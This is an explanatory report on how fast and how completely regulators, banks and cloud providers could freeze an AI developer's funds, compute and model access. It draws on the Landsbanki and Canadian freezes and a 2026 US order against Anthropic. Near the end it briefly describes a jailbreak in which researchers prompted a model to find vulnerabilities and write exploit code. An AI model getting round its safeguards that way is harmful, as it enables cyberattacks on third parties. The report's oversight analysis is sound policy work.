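# Freezing an AI company's compute, cloud accounts and money in a safety emergency: how fast, how complete and how accurate it can be

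## What would be frozen, and who is able to freeze it?

Freezing an AI company means stopping it from using its money, its computing power or its connection to customers. The authority does not take ownership of any of these and can later undo the freeze. Governments already freeze the property of terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons proliferators. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power in data centres they run, already disable the accounts of customers who break their rules. Using these tools against a developer of advanced AI in a safety emergency is a newer idea. It depends on the developer's need for compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips called accelerators) on which it trains its models and runs them for the public. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips are a good point of control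 because they are physical, so a supplier can shut a user out of them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.

Suppose a regulator suspends an AI company at six on a Friday evening. The regulator wants the company's next model to stop training and its current model to stop serving the public that night. The company's engineers could stop both if the regulator can reach them and they agree. Otherwise, the regulator has to find someone else who can.

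Something similar happened on a Friday in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by the AI company Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all users and that, according to a person close to the company, it had 90 minutes to comply. The order restricted only who could use the models, and Anthropic carried it out itself. The imagined regulator has a harder job, because it also wants to stop training and may have to act without the company's cooperation.

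### Freeze, suspension, seizure

The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), has the most worked-out definition of a freeze, which it calls "blocking". OFAC explains that blocking immediately prohibits transfers or dealings of any kind in the property. The owner keeps title to it but can exercise the usual powers of ownership only with OFAC's permission. In a seizure, by contrast, the state takes the property away.

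A cloud provider can freeze a customer's account by suspending it, which disables the account but preserves it and its data. Deletion would destroy the data, possibly including trained models, and nobody could be sure of restoring them. A fine takes some of the company's money but leaves everything running, so it is of no use in an emergency.

The difference matters because an authority in an emergency will often act on poor evidence, and it can lift a freeze that turns out to be a mistake. Even a freeze that is later lifted can do lasting harm. A training run can often resume from its last saved state, but customers who lost the service for a weekend cannot recover that time.

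### Money, compute and access

The company's money includes its bank balances, incoming payments and available credit. It reaches its rented compute through accounts with cloud providers, which can close an account, cut its quota (the number of machines the customer may run) or lower its spending limit. Customers' access is their connection to a model through a website, an app or a software interface.

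Stopping one of these may leave the others untouched. If customers lose access, the company can still train models, and its staff can still use the model. If one supplier shuts down the machines that serve the public, training may continue at another supplier's site.

Anthropic, for example, spreads its computing across several suppliers. It leased the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 accelerators, which Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes as capacity for serving customers. Anthropic has called Amazon's cloud its primary provider for training. It also built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The regulator would therefore need to reach several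 suppliers to stop both training and customer use, and it would help to know beforehand which supplier supports which activity.

The computers that serve a model to the public may be harder to find than those that train it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could serve it are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

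### Who controls each

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a means of shutdown. The intervention owner need not be the company that made the AI system.

**Banks and payment firms** see account holders, balances and transfers. They can stop money leaving or arriving, but they cannot see what a model is doing or switch off a machine. They also may not see most of the company's customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through customers' cloud accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. To stop that income at its source, a regulator would have to send its order to the cloud providers as well as the banks.

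**Cloud providers** can do more than anyone else outside the company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal to regulate AI through these firms, gives the fullest account of their abilities. A provider knows the name and billing address a customer gave, the hardware the customer ordered and the hours of use. It also commonly measures power draw and the traffic between machines. Customers can fake much of the identity information but can hardly alter the record of hardware and hours.

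A provider can use that record to work out what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the total computing power of the rented machines over the time the customer has had them. No single task could have used more than this. The provider can probably also tell whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of accelerators under a fairly constant load, with distinctive traffic between them and little to the outside internet. The provider normally cannot read the customer's code or data.

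What a provider can't see also limits what it can shut off. Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to cut off an account, since it controls the hardware physically and through its management software, the control plane. In 2024, though, a provider could not cut off one particular model without looking into the customer's code or data. It can take milder steps than cutting off the account, such as turning off a single suspicious workload, slowing access or reducing the number of machines. So on the Friday evening a provider could plausibly stop the cluster that looks like a training run and leave the rest of the account running.

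A provider that sells the company's model on its own platform, by contrast, knows which model it is selling. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock, and could presumably withdraw one without touching any machines that Anthropic rents.

Firms that are able to freeze an AI company may not be willing to. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, bill collectors, compute suppliers and direct rivals. An investor loses money if the company stays frozen, but a rival may gain customers. A regulator who relies on such a firm's advice about how much to cut, and for how long, should consider both incentives.

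**The AI company** has the most precise controls. It can switch off one model, one feature or one customer, and it knows where its own training runs are. It also has the most to lose, and Colgan and colleagues note that its switch does not affect copies running on infrastructure it does not control. Even its own controls are not always precise enough. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users and so disabled access for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

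**Data-centre operators** control the building. Often the operator and the cloud provider are the same firm. When they are not, the operator may see little more than which tenant has which racks and how much power they draw, and it can only disconnect the racks or shut the site. Colgan and colleagues warn that an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that a court order to overcome a refusal would take time. Operators are likely to matter more in future. UA.News reports that under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will supply the property and power and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A regulator who prepares only for the big cloud firms could miss some of the machines.

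**Electricity suppliers** come last: they see a meter and can cut off a whole site, though backup power may keep it running.

### Why a money freeze reaches the machines late

Accelerators keep running after a bank freezes their user's account, until the supplier turns them off. A supplier who hears only that the bank has frozen some of the customer's funds may have no reason to do that until a bill goes unpaid.

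Freezing an AI company's bank account could take weeks to affect its compute. Under the contract that Anthropic and SpaceX expanded in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. If the bank freezes the account the day after a monthly payment, the supplier may notice nothing for most of a month. Ordinary termination would then take another three months, unless the contract lets the supplier cut off a customer who does not pay.

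The supplier might act sooner. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $60 million a day across all its suppliers. Few firms would want to extend that much credit to a customer whose funds are frozen, but a supplier that is also a large shareholder might prefer to wait.

Stopping only the company's income would be even slower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, put Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. At the second-quarter rate, that would pay for more than five years of compute. A money freeze has to cover these reserves to affect the machines, and even then it has no effect until the next bill is due.

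A full blocking order of OFAC's kind, by contrast, generally forbids US persons, including companies, to deal with the blocked party at all. A US cloud provider would have to stop serving the company without waiting for a missed payment, just as a bank would have to stop paying out the company's money. Whoever drafts the order needs to decide whether it should stop the compute directly or only through missed payments.

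Freezing compute also costs the company money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A company with such commitments would still owe money for machines it was not allowed to use, unless its contracts excused it. A short freeze would be an inconvenience, but a long one could do financial damage that lifting the freeze would not undo.

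### Six stages of a freeze

"How fast is a freeze?" has no single answer, because different people start and stop the clock at different points. It helps to break the process into six stages:

1. **Decide.** The authority concludes that it has grounds to act and chooses what to stop.
2. **Issue.** It signs or publishes the order.
3. **Deliver.** The order reaches someone with the power to carry it out, who satisfies themselves that it is genuine.
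4. **Carry out.** That person blocks the funds, disables the account or switches off the model.
5. **Check.** Someone confirms that the target has really lost the use of what the order covers.
6. **Release.** The authority lifts the freeze, and the target gets its use back.

The time to effect runs from when the order is issued until the target loses use of what is frozen. The release time runs from the decision to lift the freeze until the target has full use again. The 90 minutes in the Anthropic case were a deadline, so we cannot tell from that figure alone how long the shutdown took, and it excludes any time officials spent deciding.

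Planners can easily overlook how a freeze order will reach the people who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions an authority has to answer before it can issue a sensible order, including who owns the means of shutdown and how to contact them. Finding the right engineer at a cloud provider late on a Friday could take longer than the technical work of freezing the account.

Existing reporting rules are also too slow for checking that compute has been frozen. US firms must report blocked property to OFAC within 10 business days. That is reasonable for bank balances, which stay where they are, but a regulator who ordered a freeze on Friday night could wait up to two weeks for the report. For compute, someone would have to check power draw or network traffic within minutes or hours.

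A good part of the guidance on financial freezes covers the later stages. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. Its *International Best Practices Targeted Financial Sanctions Related to Terrorism and Terrorist Financing* (2013) has separate headings for reporting after a freeze and for licences to use frozen funds. Licences matter here because a frozen AI company might need some money and machines to pay its staff, preserve its data or help the investigation.

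### Named and screened freezes

In a named freeze, the authority identifies the target itself. Under OFAC's list-based sanctions, for example, officials designate a particular person or company, and everyone holding that party's property must block it. In a screened freeze, the authority gives a description, such as "any customer training a very large model without permission", and the cloud provider or bank checks which of its customers fit it.

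Freezing a named target still requires a search. A bank that finds a similar name among its customers must work out whether that customer is the target, and OFAC publishes instructions for doing so. The bank must also check who owns its corporate customers, because a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, even if the company itself isn't listed. An AI company's subsidiaries and their cloud accounts would raise the same difficulty.

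Screening is harder because the description may fit innocent customers. For large training runs, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers what they are doing, compare the answers with the measured behaviour of the machines, and investigate when the result is unclear. That seems sensible for routine oversight, but in an emergency there may be no time for the investigation that protects innocent customers.

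A freeze can fail by missing part of its target or by affecting others. Its reach is the share of the target's accounts, money or compute that it stops. If a regulator closes the company's main cloud account but not the one its subsidiary uses, the reach is incomplete. Its precision is the share of the frozen accounts that should have been frozen. If a provider disables a university's account because the university's research resembled the banned training, precision falls. A broader freeze usually has greater reach but lower precision, and an authority that is frightened enough may accept that.

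Precision does not measure the harm a freeze does to an AI company's customers. If a provider correctly disables the company's account, every business that relied on the company's model loses it too, even though the only account frozen is one that should have been. A freeze that stops exactly the right accounts can also be wrongful, either because the danger that prompted it was not real or because the authority had no legal power to order it.

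## How quickly have governments and banks frozen money?

A government can put a freeze on money into legal force within minutes if it already has the power and knows whose money to freeze. Other tasks take longer, such as telling banks what the order means and deciding which payments should continue. The UK faced these problems when it froze the assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki in 2008, as did Canada when it froze protesters' accounts in 2022.

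Landsbanki is more like an AI company, because it was a single large firm with many customers. The Canadian case has better evidence, because bankers, police and officials had to explain their actions to Parliament, and judges later reviewed the order.

### Landsbanki: ten minutes to impose, eight months to lift

Landsbanki took deposits from British savers over the internet under the name Icesave. About 300,000 people in the UK had about £4 billion with the bank when it collapsed, according to an encyclopedia article, *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*. Iceland had put the bank into receivership. The main purpose of the freeze, according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the article, was to stop money held or controlled by the bank's UK branch from flowing back to Iceland.

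HM Treasury made *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) at 10:00 am on 8 October 2008, and it came into force at 10:10, according to the times printed on it. Parliament received it at noon, and both Houses approved it 20 days later. The Treasury used a power in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 but did not allege terrorism. It said it believed that a foreign government or foreign residents had acted, or were likely to act, to the detriment of the UK's economy.

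The ten minutes run from when the order was made to when the legal duty to obey it began. They exclude the time the Treasury spent deciding and the time needed to inform the people handling payments. An order in force at 10:10 does not stop a payment at 10:11 if the clerk handling the payment has not heard about it. Informing them probably did not take long, because the order named one firm, which had a London branch that the Treasury could contact.

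The next day the Treasury had to loosen the freeze. Its Asset Freezing Unit (2008) issued a general licence, a standing permission for dealings the order would otherwise forbid. The licence took effect at 2:30 pm on 9 October, 28 hours and 20 minutes after the freeze began. It let the London branch transfer currency and carry out foreign exchange transactions for its customers. Other banks could again operate Landsbanki's accounts on the branch's instructions. Anyone who had a contract with Landsbanki could end it, or set off what they owed the bank against what the bank owed them. Banks could also move money between accounts within the UK, which fits the aim of stopping it from going to Iceland.

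These permissions indicate what the original order had blocked. A bank handles other people's transactions, so freezing it also blocks transactions by its customers and trading partners. Freezing an AI company would similarly disrupt the businesses that rely on its models. A government that expected this could write the licence in advance and issue it with the order.

Later changes came more slowly. The Treasury made *The Landsbanki Freezing (Amendment) Order 2008* on 20 October, and it came into force the following day (HM Treasury, 2008). The freeze was aimed at a failed bank, but it also covered funds relating to Landsbanki that Iceland's government and authorities owned, held or controlled (Government of Iceland, 2009), so it led to a dispute between the two states. By January 2009 the Icelandic government was taking advice from the law firm Lovells on a legal challenge.

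The committee winding up the bank welcomed the decision to lift the freeze on 15 June 2009, about eight months after it began. Landsbanki (2009) called the decision a step towards realising the bank's assets at the best value for depositors and creditors.

### Canada: thirty hours without a text

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles to Ottawa to oppose Canada's COVID-19 rules, and others blocked border crossings. A group of ministers and senior officials met on 10, 12 and 13 February to discuss a response. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, announced the same day that the accounts of companies with trucks in the protests would be frozen.

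The banks could not act on the announcement alone. Angelina Mason, general counsel of the Canadian Bankers Association, said the text of the order came almost 30 hours later, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #18 for Declaration of Emergency*. The Logic's *Feds announced crackdown on blockade financing without the measures* (2022) reported on the Tuesday that the finance industry was still waiting to learn which rules to follow. In the meantime, the banks drew up questions based on the ministers' public statements.

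The gap also gave the protesters more than a day's warning. It is hard to tell how many used it. Michael Hatch of the Canadian Credit Union Association recalled "whispers" of large withdrawals on the Monday and Tuesday, which he attributed to people not yet knowing how narrow the measures would be, but Mason said withdrawals did not measurably increase. Neither was describing the protest leaders in particular. A company with a finance department and accounts in several countries could do far more with 30 hours' notice than a truck driver.

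Some institutions also had more notice than others. The six largest banks had a warning that something was coming, but saw the details when everyone else did. The credit unions heard of the measures when the government made them public, and at first weren't sure whether the order applied to them. Hatch thought the credit unions were a day or two behind the banks.

### Who had to be frozen

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) took effect on 15 February, as soon as the government registered it. It required banks, credit unions, insurers, fundraising platforms and payment firms to stop dealing with any "designated person", meaning anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in activities that the emergency regulations prohibited. The order did not name any of these people. The firms also had to check continuously whether they held a designated person's property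 and, if they did, tell the police or the security service without delay.

Although this was formally a screened freeze, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) turned most of it into a named freeze by sending out lists. It passed on information about 57 "entities" (18 individuals and 39 vehicles), according to a government answer to Parliament published by openparliament.ca. Some of the names came from the Ottawa and Ontario police. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) describes the people named as "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave. The RCMP denied ever sending a list of donors.

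When the police gave a bank a name, the bank looked for the customer and checked whether the account activity fitted what the police had described. Mason estimated that about 175 of the 180 accounts frozen at the largest banks came from the police lists. The banks found the rest through their own monitoring for unusual transactions. They may have found so few people without a name from the police because there were few others to find, or because a bank statement seldom shows whether someone is blocking a street.

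Mason said the banks were ready to act once the first list arrived, but she did not give the hour. We can therefore put only an upper limit on how long the order took to have an effect. Institutions began releasing accounts on 21 February, so the first freezes came within six days of the order.

One part of the order was too slow to work. It required fundraising platforms and certain payment firms that held a designated person's property to register with FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency. Registration normally takes about 30 days, but the government revoked the order after eight days, before FINTRAC had formally registered any firms.

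The police deliberately left another part of the order unused. Freeland had announced that the protesters' vehicle insurance would be suspended, and the order covered insurers. But the RCMP never sent insurers its lists, according to *No one’s auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act* (Gambrill, 2023), which reports on the public inquiry into the emergency. The government wanted the drivers to take their trucks away, and they could not have done so without insurance. A regulator could make the mistake the police avoided if it froze the money or machines that an AI company needs to shut its models down safely.

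### Release

The police and banks had not agreed in advance how to end the freezes. On 21 February the RCMP announced it was working with the banks "to build a process" for the frozen accounts. By then it had begun sending them updates about people whose status might have changed, according to the RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022). The government revoked the order on 23 February, and by the next day the institutions had released every account they had frozen under it. Some accounts stayed frozen because of separate court orders.

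So the banks took about a day from the revocation to release the accounts. That was quick, helped by the fact that there were only a few hundred accounts and nobody had taken the money out of them. Mason said the banks had been glad to learn that releasing an account only meant giving the customer access again.

It is less clear whether the freezes changed the protesters' behaviour. The government wanted to cut off funding and discourage people from taking part. When a member of Parliament asked how many leaders had stood down because of frozen accounts or the threat of them, RCMP Assistant Commissioner Michel Arcand did not have the numbers, according to Public Safety Canada (2022). The government was also using its emergency powers to clear protesters from the streets, so even a count of those who left would not show how many did so because of the freezes.

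### Why the official counts differ

Isabelle Jacques, a senior official at the Finance Department, told Parliament that institutions had frozen about 280 financial products worth about C$8 million. Her figures, in the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022), came from the industry. Other official figures range from 57 to about 290, mostly because they count different things:

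- **About 280** is the number of products, which include credit cards and lines of credit as well as bank accounts. One customer could have several.
- **About 290** is how the public inquiry reported the Finance Department's estimate, with the same total of about C$8 million. The inquiry called them accounts.
- **About 206** is a total from earlier testimony that covers banks and other institutions.
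- **180** covers only the six largest domestic banks. Credit unions had another 10.
- **57** is the number of individuals and vehicles on which the RCMP shared information. The inquiry also cites an update in which 57 people or entities accounted for 240 accounts.

The RCMP's own records may not match any of these figures. The government warned Parliament that the numbers could differ because institutions reported to the RCMP ad hoc, with no formal system. These reports were the means of checking the freeze, so the government had no single reliable count of what it had frozen.

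The money was also unevenly spread. A single payment firm held C$3.8 million of the C$8 million, and the remaining C$4.2 million averaged about C$15,000 per frozen product. A freeze on an AI company might be similarly uneven, since a few banks probably hold most of its cash.

### What the bankers told Parliament

Mason gave her fullest account to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance on 7 March 2022 (*Evidence*, 2022). She said the government normally publishes a regulation, takes questions and issues written guidance before the rule takes effect. This time everything came into force at once, so the banks relied on spoken briefings from the Finance Department. The briefings did make clear that the order did not apply to anything people had done before 15 February.

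They did not settle what to do about people who shared an account with a protester. Freezing a joint account generally means freezing all of it. The order had no humanitarian exceptions for payments such as rent or child support. The banks raised this with the Finance Department, which was still considering it when the government revoked the order. In the Landsbanki case, the UK published exceptions on the second day.

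The government later argued in court that joint accounts had to be blocked entirely, because a protester could otherwise get money through the other holder and the freeze would fail. This is a real difficulty, but blocking the whole account is a crude answer. A bank could allow the other holder a fixed sum for living costs, or pay the rent and child support directly.

Mason said the association was not aware of any account frozen in error. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the order did not require banks to notify customers, and some customers did not hear from their bank even afterwards. A customer who wanted to complain would have to go to the bank, which would usually refer them to the police. A bank also would not count freezing a protester's joint account with a spouse as an error, since the order made no exception for such accounts.

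The order also gave institutions immunity from civil claims for complying with it. Philip Lawrence, an opposition member of the committee, argued that this must have made them more inclined to freeze accounts, because they could get into trouble for missing an account but not for freezing one wrongly. Mason disagreed, replying that banks depend on their customers' trust and had tried to keep the freezes narrow. But she accepted that it was "very challenging" to dispute what the police had told them, and she did not know of a case in which a bank had refused.

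Both points seem right. A bank does not want to offend its customers, but it is unlikely to overrule the police about who is taking part in an illegal blockade. The more the banks relied on the lists, the more the accuracy of the freeze depended on the police.

### What the courts held

Court review took much longer than the freeze. The Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024, almost two years after the order. The government appealed and lost in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), which the Federal Court of Appeal decided on 16 January 2026.

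The Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the government had acted unreasonably and beyond its legal authority in declaring the emergency, according to the court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026). The financial order depended on that declaration, so in that sense every freeze was wrongful.

Disagreeing with the lower court, the Federal Court of Appeal held that the freezing clause itself did not breach section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. The court reasoned that section 8 protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. Customers briefly lost access to their money, but freezing their accounts did not disclose their financial information to anyone.

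The breach of section 8 lay in two other clauses, which governed the exchange of information between institutions and the authorities. One made institutions report a designated person's property and transactions to the police or the security service, and the other let government bodies pass information to the institutions. The judges objected that:

- nobody independent had to approve the disclosure first;
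- a bank needed only a "reason to believe" that a customer was a designated person;
- the people affected had no way to challenge their status;
- the police could use the information to prosecute them.

The judges were also troubled by how institutions were supposed to identify people. According to notes of an RCMP meeting, the police had told institutions to "leverage the news" and use information from the internet and social media. Mason had testified that the banks did not rely on outside information such as leaked donor lists. Both accounts can be true if the banks ignored the advice. The advice could still have caused many mistaken freezes if the order had lasted longer or the banks had been less cautious.

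Some of those who challenged the order argued that freezing an account with no procedural protection breached the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older statute that protects property from being taken without due process of law. The court declined to decide the question because neither of the two men before it whose accounts had been frozen had raised it.

None of this is final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. The timetable in its *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) allows written arguments until May 2027, more than five years after the eight-day freeze, and does not yet set a hearing date. Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, had earlier concluded "with reluctance" that the government did meet the threshold for emergency powers, as CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies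 Act, commission finds* reports.

### Money that no bank holds

The RCMP also circulated 170 Bitcoin addresses that had received funds linked to a crowdfunding campaign for the protest. The order covered virtual currency, but circulating an address does not freeze the coins there, because Bitcoin has no issuer that can block a payment. An exchange that recognises the address can refuse to handle the coins, but anyone with the keys can still send them elsewhere.

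Stablecoins are easier to freeze. These are crypto tokens that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Several large issuers have built a blocking function into their tokens' software. If an issuer blocks an address, the tokens there cannot move, no matter who holds the keys or what country that person is in. The issuer does not need to find the owner's bank or even know the owner's name.

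Freezing stablecoins can still be too slow. The issuer first has to confirm that the request is genuine. Some issuers then need several people to sign the freeze, and if the first signature appears on a public blockchain before the last one, an alert owner may see it and move the tokens. This matters for an AI company only to the extent that it holds reserves in stablecoins or takes payment in them.

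### Why banks can act fast

The Canadian banks had never carried out an order under the Emergencies Act, but they had often enforced sanctions. Every bank has to check its customers against official lists of sanctioned people. Mason said her members reused the systems they use for these checks to search for the names the police sent. The search software and the staff who review possible matches were in place before the emergency began.

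Banks also watch for unusual transactions as part of their duty to report suspected money laundering. FINTRAC supervises more than 24,000 Canadian businesses with duties of this kind. Normally, a bank that suspects a crime can report it to the police and leave the next step to them. The emergency order removed that discretion and required banks to freeze the money.

Banks act quickly partly because the law protects them from being sued if they obey and may penalise them if they do not. Canadian banks complied without knowing how serious the penalty for refusing would be, and this is still uncertain. The government told Parliament that the financial order had no criminal enforcement mechanism, but the Federal Court of Appeal read the Emergencies Act as making a breach of such an order an offence punishable by up to five years in prison.

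Mason also explained that under ordinary sanctions the government decides who goes on the list and who comes off, and usually states the exceptions at the start. In February 2022 the banks had to work out some of this themselves. For next time, she advised giving clear guidance and not making financial institutions judge whether a customer's conduct is illegal.

A freeze aimed at one AI company would avoid some of these problems because the order could name the company, so nobody would have to decide who counts as a protester. Banks could search for that name within minutes using their existing systems, though tracing subsidiaries would take longer. A cloud provider could also close an account, but it may lack a bank's rehearsed routine for emergency orders or its immunity from customer lawsuits.

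### The two freezes compared

| | Landsbanki, UK, 2008 | Protesters' accounts, Canada, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, on economic grounds | Emergencies Act, used for the first time |
| Announcement to legal force | In force 10 minutes after the Treasury made the order | Almost 30 hours from announcement to published text, which took effect on registration |
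| Time to effect | Legal duty after 10 minutes; hour of the first blocked payment unknown | First freezes within six days of the order; exact hour unknown |
| Amount | Sum frozen unknown; UK savers had about £4 billion in the bank | About C$8 million in about 280 financial products |
| First exceptions | General licence the next day | No humanitarian exceptions before the order ended |
| Duration | About eight months | Eight days, with all accounts released by the day after |
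| Outcome | Treasury amended the order, then lifted it; Iceland took advice on a challenge | Courts found the emergency declaration unlawful; Supreme Court appeal pending |

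## What happened when the US government acted against an AI company in 2026?

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which pushed its products out of defence work over several months. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. The June order is the closest thing so far to an emergency freeze of an AI company, although it froze no money or compute.

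Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### From a phone call to an order

On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The government issued its order on Friday afternoon, less than a day after Amazon's warning.

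The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Officials said they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat.

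The 90-minute deadline came from this phone call and ran out at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Anthropic received a written order. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* describes the call as an ultimatum to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The exact figure comes only from Anthropic's side, but in both accounts officials first asked by phone and the company left the models up.

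The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It relied on export controls and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

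The government seems to have wanted that result. Amodei realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and he phoned the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, the government deliberately used a rule about foreigners to cut off everyone, including American users.

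### Four hours and 38 minutes

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, made the only public measurement of how long the shutdown took (Willison, 2026). He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word message about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm Eastern, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive.

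The script tested only one account and only Fable 5. Axios reported that users lost access at about 10 pm, which is consistent with the script's result. No comparable measurement seems to exist for Mythos 5.

The 4 hours and 38 minutes included more than the technical work of switching off a model, which may have taken much less time. Anthropic spent some of the evening talking to officials, and it also had to work out what the letter required, write to customers and warn its resellers. Willison's script received an error message that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8, and linked to the company's statement, so someone had prepared the message before the cut-off.

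Anthropic announced the suspension before it took effect. The company's status page carried the notice at 8:50 pm Eastern, if the time on Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) is in UTC, as it appears to be. Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, and the API worked for almost another hour. Most customers would have used that hour to finish their work, but someone using the model for an attack could have done the same.

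The notice also said that Anthropic had already suspended access. A regulator who relied on it to check the freeze would have been wrong for about an hour. Willison's script was a better check and needed only an ordinary customer account.

Anthropic also had to stop sales through other companies' platforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a notice at 9:26 pm Eastern, which is reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, and AWS did so without affecting the other Claude models. The notice does not state exactly when access ended.

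GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned site for software developers, suspended Fable 5 on 12 June but did not state the hour. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a cut-off time for its cloud platform.

Some downstream firms had to fix their services afterwards. Users of GitLab, another site for developers, got errors when they selected Fable 5 until engineers removed it from the service, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that the web-hosting company Netlify reported failing requests at 4:25 am Eastern, more than six hours after Willison's script stopped working.

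### What the order left running

In June, Anthropic switched off a service that it controlled and asked its resellers to do the same. The government did not have to find Anthropic's cloud accounts, make Amazon act against a customer's wishes, or deal with a company that ignored the order. Anthropic kept the models up after the phone call but complied with the written directive, even though it publicly disagreed with it, so it seems to have acted because of the legal order.

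The directive did not require Anthropic to stop training, and no one froze a cloud account or a bank account. Anthropic kept the models, its machines and the income from its other products. Its research may have suffered a little because, as Axios notes, many of its foreign-born employees needed the two models for their work. But the June case offers little evidence of how long the regulator imagined earlier would need to stop a training run on a Friday night.

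The order cut off people whom the government had no particular reason to fear. The legal software company Legion sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, probably lost access too, since Anthropic disabled the models for all users. This is unconfirmed, because the only direct claim that AISI lost access is in Gallagher's blog post *When the Government Pulls the Plug on AI*, which gives no source for it.

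AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If it did lose access, the shutdown cut off one of the few outside groups able to judge whether the danger was real. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a separate, later decision by Anthropic not to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing.

### Was the danger real?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials maintained that this bypass, or "jailbreak", unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). A US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic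 said the White House had never raised it with them.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

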